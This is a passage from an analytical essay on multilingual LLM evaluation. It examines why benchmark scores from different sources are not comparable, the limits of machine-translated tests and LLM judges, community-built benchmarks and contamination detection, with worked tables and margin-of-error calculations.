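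A pass shows that the message was understood, but the writing may still be clumsy, rude or culturally odd. A model could even pass with broken Yoruba that no Yoruba speaker would understand, as long as its copy makes the same mistakes and understands it. Song and colleagues checked 160 conversations by hand, all in English or Korean, so they have not ruled this out for low-resource languages.

MUG-Eval also reports correlations of at least 0.75 with three existing benchmarks. These are limited evidence that it measures writing, because two of the benchmarks test comprehension and the third relies on an LLM judge. MUG-Eval is therefore best at finding languages in which a model clearly can't communicate, which is useful where no other test of writing exists.

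### The tools need the data that is missing

Most tools that make testing cheaper are trained on text or labelled examples in the language being tested. Where these are scarce, machine translation makes more errors and LLM judges miss more mistakes. The tools therefore help least in the languages with the fewest tests. A team that uses an LLM judge to avoid paying human raters still needs ratings from Yoruba speakers to check whether the judge is reliable in Yoruba.

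Many teams skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. Eight did not compare the judge with human or other reliable labels in any language, and three of those eight used it on low-resource languages. Another team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

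This circularity can be partly avoided. Someone still has to collect human ratings first, but a few hundred may be enough to show which questions an automated judge can handle. The judge can then mark thousands of answers to those questions.

### What community projects have achieved

African and Indian projects show that people can build good tests without waiting for better tools. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of natively authored test data of any region. They credit this to datasets such as AfroBench, IrokoBench and MasakhaNER, a collection for finding names in African-language text. The region has relatively little digital text, but its test builders rely less on translation than Europe's do.

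Pariksha shows that people can grade reliably too. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, including some about local customs. Three workers then graded each answer on smartphones, recruited by Karya, a data company that hires in rural and marginalised communities. When they scored answers one at a time, their agreement with one another was similar in all ten languages, but GPT-4's agreement with them was especially low in Bengali and Odia. The problem in those two languages was GPT-4's grading, and recruitment and training could fix the shortage of trained human graders.

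*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) introduces Samiksha, which involves communities earlier in the process. Civil society groups and users in India helped decide what a test of health chatbots should ask and how to score the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues took 810 of Samiksha's questions, in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and asked people and LLM judges to choose the better of two answers. The judges agreed much less with people (kappa of 0.13) than with one another (0.45).

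This approach spreads slowly, and Uppadhyay and colleagues note that the datasets with the strongest local grounding cover the fewest languages. Pariksha's ten languages all have millions of speakers, and Karya already had workers in every Indian state. For a language with a few thousand speakers, a team would first have to find people with time to write and grade the questions, and perhaps agree with them on how to spell the answers.

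## Why can scores from different sources not simply be combined?

If someone collected every published score for a model in Swahili, many would not be comparable, because teams use different translations of a test, give models different instructions and mark the answers in different ways. These choices can change a score by anywhere from less than one point to more than forty.

### One cell, four scores

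MGSM, one of the most common multilingual tests, consists of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages, including Swahili. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, ran eleven models on it. They began with the original questions and a marking program from the data science site Kaggle. Then they corrected the questions, wrote a new marking program and reported the results for every combination of questions and program. The table shows the Swahili scores of three models.

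| Questions | Marking program | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kaggle | 75.6 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Original | New | 76.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Corrected | Kaggle | 79.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Corrected | New | 81.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 |

All these scores come from one team, so we can trace the differences. In Swahili, they come mostly from the questions. If one paper had reported GPT-5's score on the original questions and another had reported DeepSeek V3's on the corrected ones, both scores would be 95.2, and a reader would conclude that the models were equally good. When both models answer the same questions, GPT-5 leads by 7.2 points on the original version and 3.2 points on the corrected one.

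The marking program matters much more in some other languages. GPT-5 first scored 80.0 in French, well below its score in Swahili. French uses a comma as the decimal sign, and a French answer may give two thousand as "2.000", which the Kaggle program reads as 2. The new program alone raised the score to 90.0, and the corrected questions brought it to 98.4. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali digits, which the Kaggle program did not accept. The new program raised its score from 45.2 to 86.4, moving it from far below the smaller Gemma 3 12B, which had first scored 74.0, to above it.

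Peter and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages mostly disappears for the strongest models. This may partly result from how they corrected the test. They looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the question if the models still failed. This method finds errors that make a question harder but tends to miss those that make it easier, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat generous. The test did contain real errors, including a German problem that asked how many girls were in the scouts when the English original asked how many were not. Some gaps also remain after the corrections, such as GPT-OSS 20B's scores of 99.6 in English and 81.2 in Swahili.

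Chance adds further uncertainty. With 250 questions, the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 88% is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 250) = 0.04,

or about four points either way. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore mean nothing, even if both teams did everything in the same way.

### Eight conditions that have to match

At least eight conditions must match before two scores are comparable. The table gives a measured effect for seven of them, from Peter and colleagues and two other studies. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on difficult exam questions in 29 languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 101 languages.

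| Condition | Example | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemma 4 31B before and after its training as a chat assistant, on grammar | 85.6 → 76.1 | Chen and Jumelet |
| Prompt language | Gemma 3 27B with a short introduction in English or in the language tested, on grammar | 79.7 → 81.6 | Chen and Jumelet |
| Worked examples | GPT-4.1 with no examples or five, on exam questions in English | up 3.7 points | Xuan and colleagues |
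| Reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning off or on, on exam questions in Swahili | 56.3 → 70.8 | Xuan and colleagues |
| Translation | DeepSeek V3 on original or corrected maths questions in Swahili | 88.0 → 95.2 | Peter and colleagues |
| Choice of items | 588 exam questions instead of 11,759, average of several models | 1.1 points apart | Xuan and colleagues |
| Metric and marking | Gemma 3 27B with the old or new marking program, on maths in Bengali | 45.2 → 86.4 | Peter and colleagues |
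| Date of an online model | The same model name before and after an update | not measured in these studies | – |

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for a mismatch between sources, because the effects vary too much between models and languages. Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score by 14.5 points in Swahili but lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's score in Yoruba from 25.7 to 18.8. The new marking program did not change Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the original Bengali questions. The effects of separate changes also do not add up. In Bengali, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points from the new marking program alone and 1.2 from the corrected questions alone, but 8.4 from both together.

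Evaluators may need to report the language a model reasoned in, as well as whether reasoning was on, because the language also affects scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested instructions to think in the language of the question, which the models mostly did not follow in Bengali and Yoruba. When a stronger technique forced them to reason in Yoruba, their accuracy fell substantially. A model that reasons in English and answers in Yoruba may therefore do better than one that uses Yoruba throughout.

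The language of the instructions seems to matter less for stronger models. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that it changed the scores of three leading systems by less than a point, while a small open model did better with instructions in the language of the text. Earlier work with ChatGPT had instead found that English instructions were better. Xuan and colleagues found that worked examples helped more in African languages than in English. Differences in instruction language or worked examples are therefore likely to distort comparisons most where a model is weak, which is often in low-resource languages.

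If an LLM judge marks the answers, the sources must also use the same judge and the same instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of instructing four judges in 27 languages. The effect of the instructions depended on the judge, the task and the language, so advice based on English tests may not apply to other languages.

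The effect of the test date is harder to study, because outsiders can't rerun the old version of an online model. A tester who recorded the date and saved the answers can at least compare those answers with new ones.

### Can the method change the ranking?

The study by Chen and Jumelet shows that a change of method can reorder models even when the test items stay the same. They used MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are identical except for one word ending, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act". They tested models in four ways:

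- The direct method checks which sentence the model considers more probable. Nobody asks the model a question.
- The English-prompt method does the same after a line such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- The native-prompt method puts that line in the language tested.
- The question method asks the model, in English, which sentence is correct and accepts only "1" or "2" as an answer.

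This table shows the average accuracy of the largest chat model from each of six families. Guessing would give 50.

| Model | Direct | English prompt | Native prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
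| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 54.8 |

Gemma 4 ranks fifth of six on the direct method and first on the question method. Llama 3 does well on the first three methods but not much better than guessing on the last. Two papers that used different methods could therefore rank the models differently on grammar, even if neither contained a mistake.

Results are more stable across the versions from before chat training, where Gemma 4 ranks first on all four methods. Chen and Jumelet describe the drop in scores after chat training as a loss of grammatical competence. I doubt that Gemma 4 has forgotten much grammar, because its direct score fell by 9.5 points but its question score fell by only two. Chen and Jumelet also put the sentences in a chat format for the chat models but used plain text for the earlier versions, so the format may explain part of the drop.

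The broad ranking of languages seems steadier. On the direct method, all six model families did better in languages with more web text. The chat models averaged 94.5 in the seven languages with the most text and 62.5 in the 36 with the least. When Chen and Jumelet used the question method on Gemma 3 27B instead, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points in the top group and 4.7 in the bottom one, so the gap hardly changed. The smallest Gemma 3 model, however, fell by 22.8 points in the top group and 3.5 in the bottom one. This made the two groups look about 19 points closer together, because the model could barely answer the question in any language.

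The rankings of individual languages are more likely to change. Some languages' scores consistently drop more than others' when the model has to answer a question, and some languages have very few test pairs. Warlpiri has 12, so a single pair moves its score by more than eight points. The study also covers only subject-verb agreement, with reasoning switched off, and other tasks may be more or less sensitive to the method.

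### MMMLU, Global MMLU and MMLU-ProX

Test names are another source of confusion. Three popular multilingual tests descend from MMLU, an English collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Test | Languages | Answer options | How the questions were translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14 | 4 | Professional translators |
| Global MMLU | 42 | 4 | Professionals, volunteers and Google Translate |
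| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 10 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, with checks by other models and experts |

MMMLU and Global MMLU share their English source but differ in translation. Cohere calls Global MMLU "human-verified" on its page about the test, though Xuan and colleagues point out that its translations vary in quality because they come from such different sources. Global MMLU also marks which questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture. MMLU-ProX is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English successor to MMLU with more reasoning and more answer options.

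The number of options alone makes the scores mean different things. Someone who guesses gets about 25% on a test with four options and 10% on one with ten. A score of 55 is therefore

(55 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 40%

of the way from guessing to a perfect score on Global MMLU, and

(55 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 50%

of the way on MMLU-ProX, whose questions are also harder.

Scores far below the guessing rate suggest a measurement problem. On MMLU-ProX, InternLM3-8B scored 0.0% in Czech but 28.9% in Serbian and 27.5% in Ukrainian. Random guessing would almost certainly have got some of the Czech questions right. The model probably didn't give its answers in a form that the marking program could read, so the zero shows almost nothing about its knowledge of Czech.

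Scores reported under the same test name can come from different translations. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) compares three versions of the same 2,378 MMLU questions in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian, made with DeepL, ChatGPT and human-edited Google Translate. The DeepL version scored highest on an automatic quality metric in all five languages. The researchers made that version themselves, but not the metric. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that scores rose by an average of 0.94% after researchers retranslated MMLU into seven languages.

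Differences between versions of a benchmark may affect models' scores more than their ranking. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), every model averaged lower on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, but the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Comparing models on the same version is therefore fairly safe, but when their scores come from different versions, a gap between them could be due to the translation rather than the models.

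Developers' own figures are hard to compare because they can come from different tests. Google DeepMind reports an MMMLU score for Gemma 4, while Anthropic reports Global MMLU scores for Claude, so a buyer cannot tell from these which model is better in, say, Hindi. Corrected tests make comparison harder still, because "MGSM" in a paper may now refer to either the original or the corrected version that Peter and colleagues released.

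### How a weaker model gets a higher average

Even when two teams run a test in exactly the same way, their averages may cover different languages. Suppose the developer of model A reports an average over 15 well-resourced languages, and the developer of model B reports one over 40: the same 15 plus 25 others in which both models do worse. Model B's average could then be lower even if it does better than model A in every language.

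| Model | 15 well-resourced languages | 25 other languages | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 (not published) | 80 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 69.4 |

Model B's average is

(15 × 85 + 25 × 60) ÷ 40 = 69.4.

Model A is five points worse in both groups, but its published average is more than ten points higher. Over all 40 languages, it would have scored 64.4. Testing more languages can therefore make a developer's model look worse, which gives developers a reason to stop at 15.

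Averages taken over different sets of languages can reverse the ranking of two models. In the results of Xuan and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B averages 61.9 over 15 languages (eleven European languages plus Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese), while Qwen3-32B averages 59.9 over all 29 languages in the test. A reader who saw only these two numbers would choose Gemma, although Qwen scores higher in each of the 15 languages and averages 67.7 across them.

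Averaging both models' scores over the same languages solves this problem, but someone who chooses a model by its average may still get the one that is worse in their language. Over all 29 languages, Qwen averages 59.9 and Gemma 56.6. In Zulu, however, Gemma scores 40.7 and Qwen 17.9, and Gemma also scores higher in Swahili and Yoruba.

Scores can be hard to compare even within a single benchmark suite, because its tasks cover different sets of languages. Choenni and colleagues note that researchers often compare the tasks' averages directly anyway. If a model has a lower average on finding names than on answering questions in XTREME-R, the cause may be the task itself or the additional languages it covers.

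### When the model has already seen the test

Two scores can also differ because one model's training data included the test. This contamination can cross languages. A model trained on the English version of a maths problem and its answer may answer the Swahili translation correctly without working it out. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found evidence of such transfer.

Their October 2026 audit used two detectors to look for contamination in seven fairly small open models. The first, STAMP, checks whether a model does better on the exact wording of a test than on nine paraphrases, and flags that combination of model and language if the difference is statistically significant. In the second, the Data Contamination Quiz, the model has to pick the original test item from among versions in which synonyms replace some of the words. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

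| Dataset | Model–language pairs flagged by STAMP | Items recognised in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 1.2% | – |
| INCLUDE | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | 0.0% | 21.7% |

The two detectors agree about PAWS-X (2019) and MGSM (2022). They disagree about AfriMGSM (2024), which STAMP flags in 21.0% of pairs although its quiz average is below the guessing rate. The other six datasets, four of them from 2024 or 2025, have STAMP rates below 5%. At the threshold the team used, STAMP would flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, so these low rates are not evidence of contamination.

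STAMP's results are not good evidence that the tests are clean, especially the translated ones. If a model has memorised the answer to an English question, that should help it about equally with a Hindi translation and with a paraphrase of that translation. STAMP looks for a difference between the two, so it would probably miss this kind of leak. On FLORES, a translation test from 2021, earlier methods that look for overlapping text flagged all seven models tested, while STAMP flagged almost none, which is another reason for caution.

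Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that both detectors are weaker in low-resource languages. A language model writes the paraphrases for STAMP and the altered sentences for the quiz, and it writes them less well in these languages. In the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, the altered sentences differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU. The quiz was close to unsolvable in eight of the 85 combinations of dataset and language, regardless of what the model being tested had seen in training.

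Recognition was higher in English than in other languages, at 45.7% against 15.3% for AfriMGSM. Models may have seen more English test items, but the same gap would appear if the quiz worked less well in other languages. The dataset name in the question also affects recognition. Gemma 3 12B's recognition rate for the same 100 English problems differed by 23 points depending on whether the question called them AfriMGSM or MGSM.

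A high MGSM score in the Swahili maths cell may therefore partly reflect memorisation, to an unknown extent. The comparison between English and Swahili is also suspect because, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge, the gap will look larger than it is if models have seen more of the English questions.

### Shared software and evaluation cards

Many of these differences would disappear if everyone ran tests with the same software. Peter and colleagues point to machine translation, where teams calculated BLEU scores in incompatible ways until a standard program, SacreBLEU, made the scores comparable.

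For language models, the nearest equivalent is EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as widely adopted. It covers more than 60 tasks, including XNLI and the reading test Belebele. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used it to run 29 models but needed custom code for the natively authored tests. Chen and Jumelet also used it, and their four methods still produced different rankings. With common software, two teams that choose the same settings follow the same procedure, but they still have to agree on the settings.

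Luo and colleagues built GlotEval specifically for multilingual evaluation. It brings together 22 benchmarks and standardizes their language labels, so a search for Mandarin finds datasets labelled "zh", "zho" or "cmn". According to Luo and colleagues, most other toolkits use English prompts whatever the language of the task. GlotEval lets testers choose a prompt for each language and can translate prompts into more than 130 languages.

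Prompting a model in the language being tested is useful, but it can introduce a mismatch. GlotEval's benchmarks include over 1,500 languages, and it uses an English prompt when it has none in the language being tested. A tester who asks for native prompts may therefore compare Finnish results from a Finnish prompt with results in a smaller language from an English one. Using the same prompt language throughout avoids this, but may underrate some models in languages where a native prompt would have helped.

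Developers could also keep their own software and describe what they did. The evaluation card that Uppadhyay and colleagues propose would require developers to list the datasets for each language and account for contamination. To be useful for comparisons, the card would also need to state the eight conditions above. The entry for DeepSeek V3 in Swahili, for example, would be a score of 95.2 on the 250 questions of the corrected MGSM, from a single run at default settings, with the last number in each response counted as the answer.

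The card is still a proposal, and current practice falls far short of it. Only three of the 23 model releases in the audit reported any test for contamination, and all three used techniques designed for English. Filling in a card would take very little work, since developers must already know which settings they used. They may be less willing to publish a separate score for every language, because weak scores would then be visible.

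Publishing the models' answers would help even more than a card. GlotEval can already save every prompt and answer to a file. With Gemma's Bengali answers, anyone could have noticed the digits, rescored the test and corrected the 45.2 without running the model. Saved answers can't repair a bad translation or show what a model saw in training, but they would let researchers recompute many old scores with the same metric.

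## Can machine translation supply the missing tests?

Machine translation costs very little compared with the thousands of dollars per language that human translators charge for a test. A system could translate an English test into every language it handles within hours, and every language would get the same questions. But nobody could be sure whether a low score came from the model or the translation.

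Much multilingual testing already relies on translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues classify 56% of the dataset–language pairs in their audit as translated from English, 36% as natively authored and 8% as partly adapted, but they don't separate human from machine translation. In Wu and colleagues' collection, human translators translated 13.2% of benchmarks, and Google Translate, GPT models and other systems translated about 19%. The combined share is lower than the audit's 56% partly because Wu and colleagues count each benchmark once, however many languages it covers.

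### XTREME's machine-translated tests

In 2020, Hu and colleagues used an in-house machine translation system to translate the English versions of XQuAD (questions about a passage) and XNLI (inference between two sentences) into the rest of XTREME's 40 languages. Professionals had already translated both tests into some of these languages, so the team could compare mBERT's scores on the two versions.

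| Language | XQuAD, human | XQuAD, machine | XNLI, human | XNLI, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.6 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| German | 70.6 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Chinese | 58.0 | 48.5 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Average of all languages compared | 62.6 | 59.7 | 64.3 | 66.7 |

On average, the machine-translated tests underestimated mBERT by 3.0 F1 points on question answering and overestimated its accuracy on inference by 2.4 points. Both errors were larger in Hindi, and in Chinese the question-answering score fell by 9.5 points.

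Differences between the two tasks could explain the opposite directions. In XQuAD, a model has to pick out the exact words of the answer, so a garbled name or date in the passage can make a question unanswerable. In XNLI, it only has to judge how two sentences relate. Translationese tends to keep the patterns of the source language, so a model that learned the task from English examples may handle English-like Hindi better than natural Hindi.

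Whether machine translation raises or lowers a test score can also depend on the model's training. When Hu and colleagues trained mBERT on machine-translated examples, it averaged 68.7 on the human translations of XQuAD and 72.7 on machine translations. In Thai, the two scores were 36.9 and 79.5. The model had probably learned the translation system's patterns, since an in-house system produced both the training examples and the machine-translated test. The same could happen to any model trained on a lot of machine-translated text.

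### Four tests in 198 languages

Choenni and colleagues went much further in their 2024 preprint, using NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, to translate four tests into 198 languages. Two of the tests, XNLI and PAWS-X, came from XTREME. The others were XCOPA, where the tested model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and XStoryCloze, where it picks which of two endings fits a short story. Questions in all four tests have only two or three possible answers.

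The team fine-tuned XLM-R (in two sizes) on English examples and prompted BLOOMz and Aya-101 in English. For each model, they excluded languages whose script it was not trained on, which left 196 languages for XLM-R and 168 for BLOOMz.

Choenni and colleagues compared each model's scores on human and machine translations in the 25 languages where at least one test had a human translation, and found an average difference of 2.6 points. They also compared how the two versions ranked each model's languages from best to worst, and found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. They called the differences negligible and concluded that machine translation can offer a reliable alternative to human translation.

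The models differ in a way the average does not show. The table gives each model's mean scores on XStoryCloze in the ten languages with both versions, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (large) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| BLOOMz | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Aya-101 | 92.1 | 87.4 |

Aya scored almost five points lower on the machine-translated stories than on the human translations, while XLM-R's score barely changed, so Aya's lead over XLM-R shrank from 11.9 points to 7.3. This may be because garbled stories most reduce the score of a model that would otherwise have answered nearly everything correctly. Aya may also have seen the human translations in training, since earlier studies cited in the audit flagged seven of ten models for contamination on XStoryCloze. If the first explanation is right, translation errors matter more for today's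 models, which are far stronger than any of these three.

Machine translation can also make a model look better than it is. On XCOPA in Quechua, XLM-R scored 49 with the human translation, no better than guessing, and 59 with the machine translation.

### Do benchmarks flatter models in low-resource languages?

Choenni and colleagues then used their translations to check whether the low-resource languages in existing tests are typical. They counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of a model's training data, and they grouped languages the model had not seen separately. For each test, they compared the low-resource languages in the original version with all the low-resource languages in their translated version, using machine-translated items for both.

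| Model and test | Low-resource languages in the original test | All low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, XNLI | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| XLM-R, XCOPA | 66.4 | 61.7 |
| BLOOMz, XCOPA | 63.0 | 54.3 |
| BLOOMz, XStoryCloze | 79.4 | 64.5 |
| Aya, XCOPA | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Aya, XStoryCloze | 85.5 | 86.4 |

According to the preprint's introduction, the usual selections overestimate performance on low-resource languages by up to 7%. That figure does not match the results, where the text gives a maximum of 8.7 points and the largest gap in the table is 14.9. The pattern is also weak for Aya, the strongest model, which did slightly better on the wider set of languages in two of the three tests. For high-resource languages, the usual selections were fairly representative.

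Scores in the added languages could also be lower because NLLB translates into them worse than into the languages the benchmarks already include, even if the models understand all the languages equally well. No human translations exist for most of the added languages, so the experiment can't separate poor translation from poor understanding. Benchmarks probably do favour the better-served low-resource languages, but the size of the effect is unknown.

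### From "reliable" to "not yet fully reliable"

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues published a revised version, *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, in November 2025 at WMT, a conference on machine translation. They describe machine translation as "not yet a fully reliable method" for evaluating multilingual models, but still consider it too useful to ignore.

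The scores did not change between the two versions. The main addition is an analysis of translation errors, in which the language model Gemma 3 27B marked major and minor errors. Mistranslations and omissions were the most common. One English sentence reads "I'm talking about the same things they did", meaning the things they talked about, but the Spanish translation refers to the things they had done. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, such an error can change the correct answer.

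Items that Aya answered correctly in the human translation but wrongly in the machine translation usually had slightly more major errors than average. Rajaee and colleagues therefore removed every item with more than two major errors and repeated the comparison for Aya. They report that this reduced the gap between human and machine translation in most cases, but their table shows a reduction in only 12 of 35. The gap stayed the same in 19 cases, some of which had no gap to begin with, and grew in four.

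One reason may be that Gemma is not a dependable checker. It marked a major error in a Spanish sentence for omitting the words "as to", although the sentence kept the full meaning. It would probably do worse in Quechua, where it found an average of 2.3 major errors per item, compared with 0.7 in Italian. The more cautious verdict of 2025 fits the evidence better than the original one.

Both versions also describe practical problems that would be worse for other kinds of test. NLLB tended to skip sentences when it translated whole paragraphs, so the team had to feed it one sentence at a time. When given only a name, date or place, it often added words that were not in the original. This makes question-answering tests such as XQuAD hard to translate, because their answers are often short phrases of this kind. The preprint acknowledges that the method might suit only classification tasks, in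 which the model chooses from a few fixed answers.

Newer translation systems make fewer mistakes, but the choice of system still affects the scores. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compares the scores of 19 models on new and older machine translations of three tests. All the models scored higher on the new translations, except one model on one test.

### The AI Language Proficiency Monitor

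*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* describes a leaderboard that already relies on machine translation for many of its languages. The leaderboard's developers work at Germany's development ministry, the German development agency GIZ and the research centre DFKI. They want the results to help donors and policymakers as well as researchers.

For translation and sorting sentences by topic, the monitor uses human-translated data in 200 languages. For exam questions, science questions and school maths, it uses human translations where its developers can find them and Google Translate to fill the gaps among the 100 most widely spoken languages. Machine translation adds 61 languages for the exam test MMLU, 94 for the science test ARC and 73 for the maths test MGSM. Most smaller languages still have only the translation and topic-sorting tests, which low-resource languages were most likely to have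 already.

The developers tested translation systems on FLORES+, a set of human-translated sentences, and found that Google Translate did better than any general-purpose language model. This was a sensible way to choose a system, but it can't show which maths problems lost a number or a "not" in translation. The paper doesn't describe any review of the translated questions by speakers of the languages.

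Sample size is an even bigger limitation. To save money, the monitor ran only ten items for each combination of model, task and language. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10) = 0.28,

or 28 points either way. A score for one model on maths in Somali is therefore close to useless, whatever the quality of the translation. Averages over many models and tasks are much steadier and can still show a donor which languages models serve worst.

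### Questions about America in perfect Swahili

Better translation would not solve every problem, because some questions are about a country other than the one the translated test is meant for. A team led by Cohere had 200 people review 2,850 English questions from MMLU, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three people judged each question, and by majority vote 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

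| Subjects | Questions reviewed | Share that depend on culture, region or dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 2–3% |
| Other | 100 | 64% |

Among the questions with a single region label, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and 86.5% of the culture labels were Western. The questions in one subject, moral scenarios, are about right and wrong according to "moral standards in the US". Even a flawless Swahili translation of such a question tests whether a model can recall American norms in Swahili, an ability few people in Tanzania need.

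The Cohere team also examined whether these questions affect the ranking of 14 models. Compared with the ranking on all the reviewed questions, an average of 5.7 models changed places on the culturally dependent questions and 3.4 on the rest. Part of this difference is expected because the culturally dependent questions make up only 28% of the sample, and a ranking based on the other 72% will naturally resemble the overall ranking.

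Test builders can avoid the problem by starting from local material. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) points to INCLUDE, which incorporates collections such as TurkishMMLU and PersianMMLU, and to EXAMS, which uses high-school exams.

### Do local tests agree better with users?

Wu and colleagues compared how well translated and local tests match users' preferences. They ranked 30 models by score on each test and by rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a test's ranking was identical to Chatbot Arena's.

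| Test | Subject | How the items were produced | Correlation in Chinese | Range in the languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Maths | Human translation | 0.86 | 0.71–0.86 |
| ARC | Science | Machine translation | 0.82 | 0.74–0.82 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Written in Chinese | 0.68 | Chinese only |
| Global MMLU | US-centred exams | Mostly human translation | 0.49 | 0.33–0.49 |
| MMLU | US-centred exams | Machine translation | 0.47 | 0.30–0.47 |
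| XQuAD | Questions about a passage | Human translation | 0.11 | 0.11–0.30 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests are crucial, because CMMLU matched users' preferences better than either translation of MMLU. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one local test in one well-resourced language. With only 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.47 is about 0.14 to 0.71, so chance could account for much of CMMLU's advantage.

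They also credit human translation for Global MMLU's slightly higher correlations, but its advantage over the machine-translated MMLU is at most 0.03 in each of the five languages. The subject of a test seems to matter much more. Machine-translated science questions matched users' preferences far better than professionally translated questions about Wikipedia passages. However, all five languages have good translation systems, and users' preferences are a limited standard because people may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, especially on subjects they don't know well.

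### Translation is worst where tests are scarcest

The evidence from Chinese, French or Spanish may not apply to Igbo, because translation systems, like other models, need text in a language. NLLB's average chrF++ score was 52.5 for the languages best represented in XLM-R's training data, 46.1 for the low-resource ones and 40.3 for those absent from it. chrF++ scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but this decline is to be expected.

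Even good systems leave much for people to correct. When professionals reviewed Google's translations of MMLU into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish for Global MMLU, they edited 38.5% of the questions, though many of the edits may have improved only the style. In 16 other languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Shona and Somali, Global MMLU consists entirely of unedited machine translation. Amharic is labelled as community translated, but a language could qualify for this label with as few as 50 human-translated items out of about 14,000.

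Most languages have no translation system to begin with. If someone used NLLB to translate a test for each of the 15 task categories into all 202 of its languages, the result would be

202 × 15 = 3,030 cells,

or about 3% of the grid of 7,000 languages. These are mostly the cells that affect the most people, though. The monitor's developers estimate that the 100 to 200 languages in their tests cover 80–95% of the world's speakers.

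### What a machine-translated test is good for

Despite these objections, machine-translated tests are still useful for coarse screening. In the 25 languages Choenni and colleagues could check, scores on human and machine translations never differed by more than about ten points. On the machine-translated XNLI, where guessing would give 33, XLM-R scored 87 in English, 69 in Hausa and 39 in Yoruba. The gap between Hausa and Yoruba is too large to be ordinary translation noise, although a complete failure of the translation system in Yoruba could still explain it. A developer who saw this result would have good reason to pay for a human-made test in Yoruba.

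The case for machine-translating maths and science tests is also fairly good, because few of the questions depend on a culture and the answers are usually easy to mark. A small check by speakers of the language would make it much stronger. If they reviewed 200 randomly chosen items and found that the translation had changed the correct answer in ten, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take three percentage points. Users of the test would then know roughly how much of a gap in scores the translation could explain. The check would cost about $200 per language at the rate Han and colleagues paid their checkers, which was about a dollar per item.

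Without such a check, a machine-translated test can't show that a strong model has closed the last few points of the gap between its scores in English and in another language, or that it meets a fixed pass mark. Even if the translation is accurate, the test is a poor basis for claims about a model's knowledge of local law, history or customs. And because the questions were first written in English, it can't show whether a model understands the proverbs, spellings and mixtures of languages that people use when they write their own questions.

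## Can a missing score be predicted?

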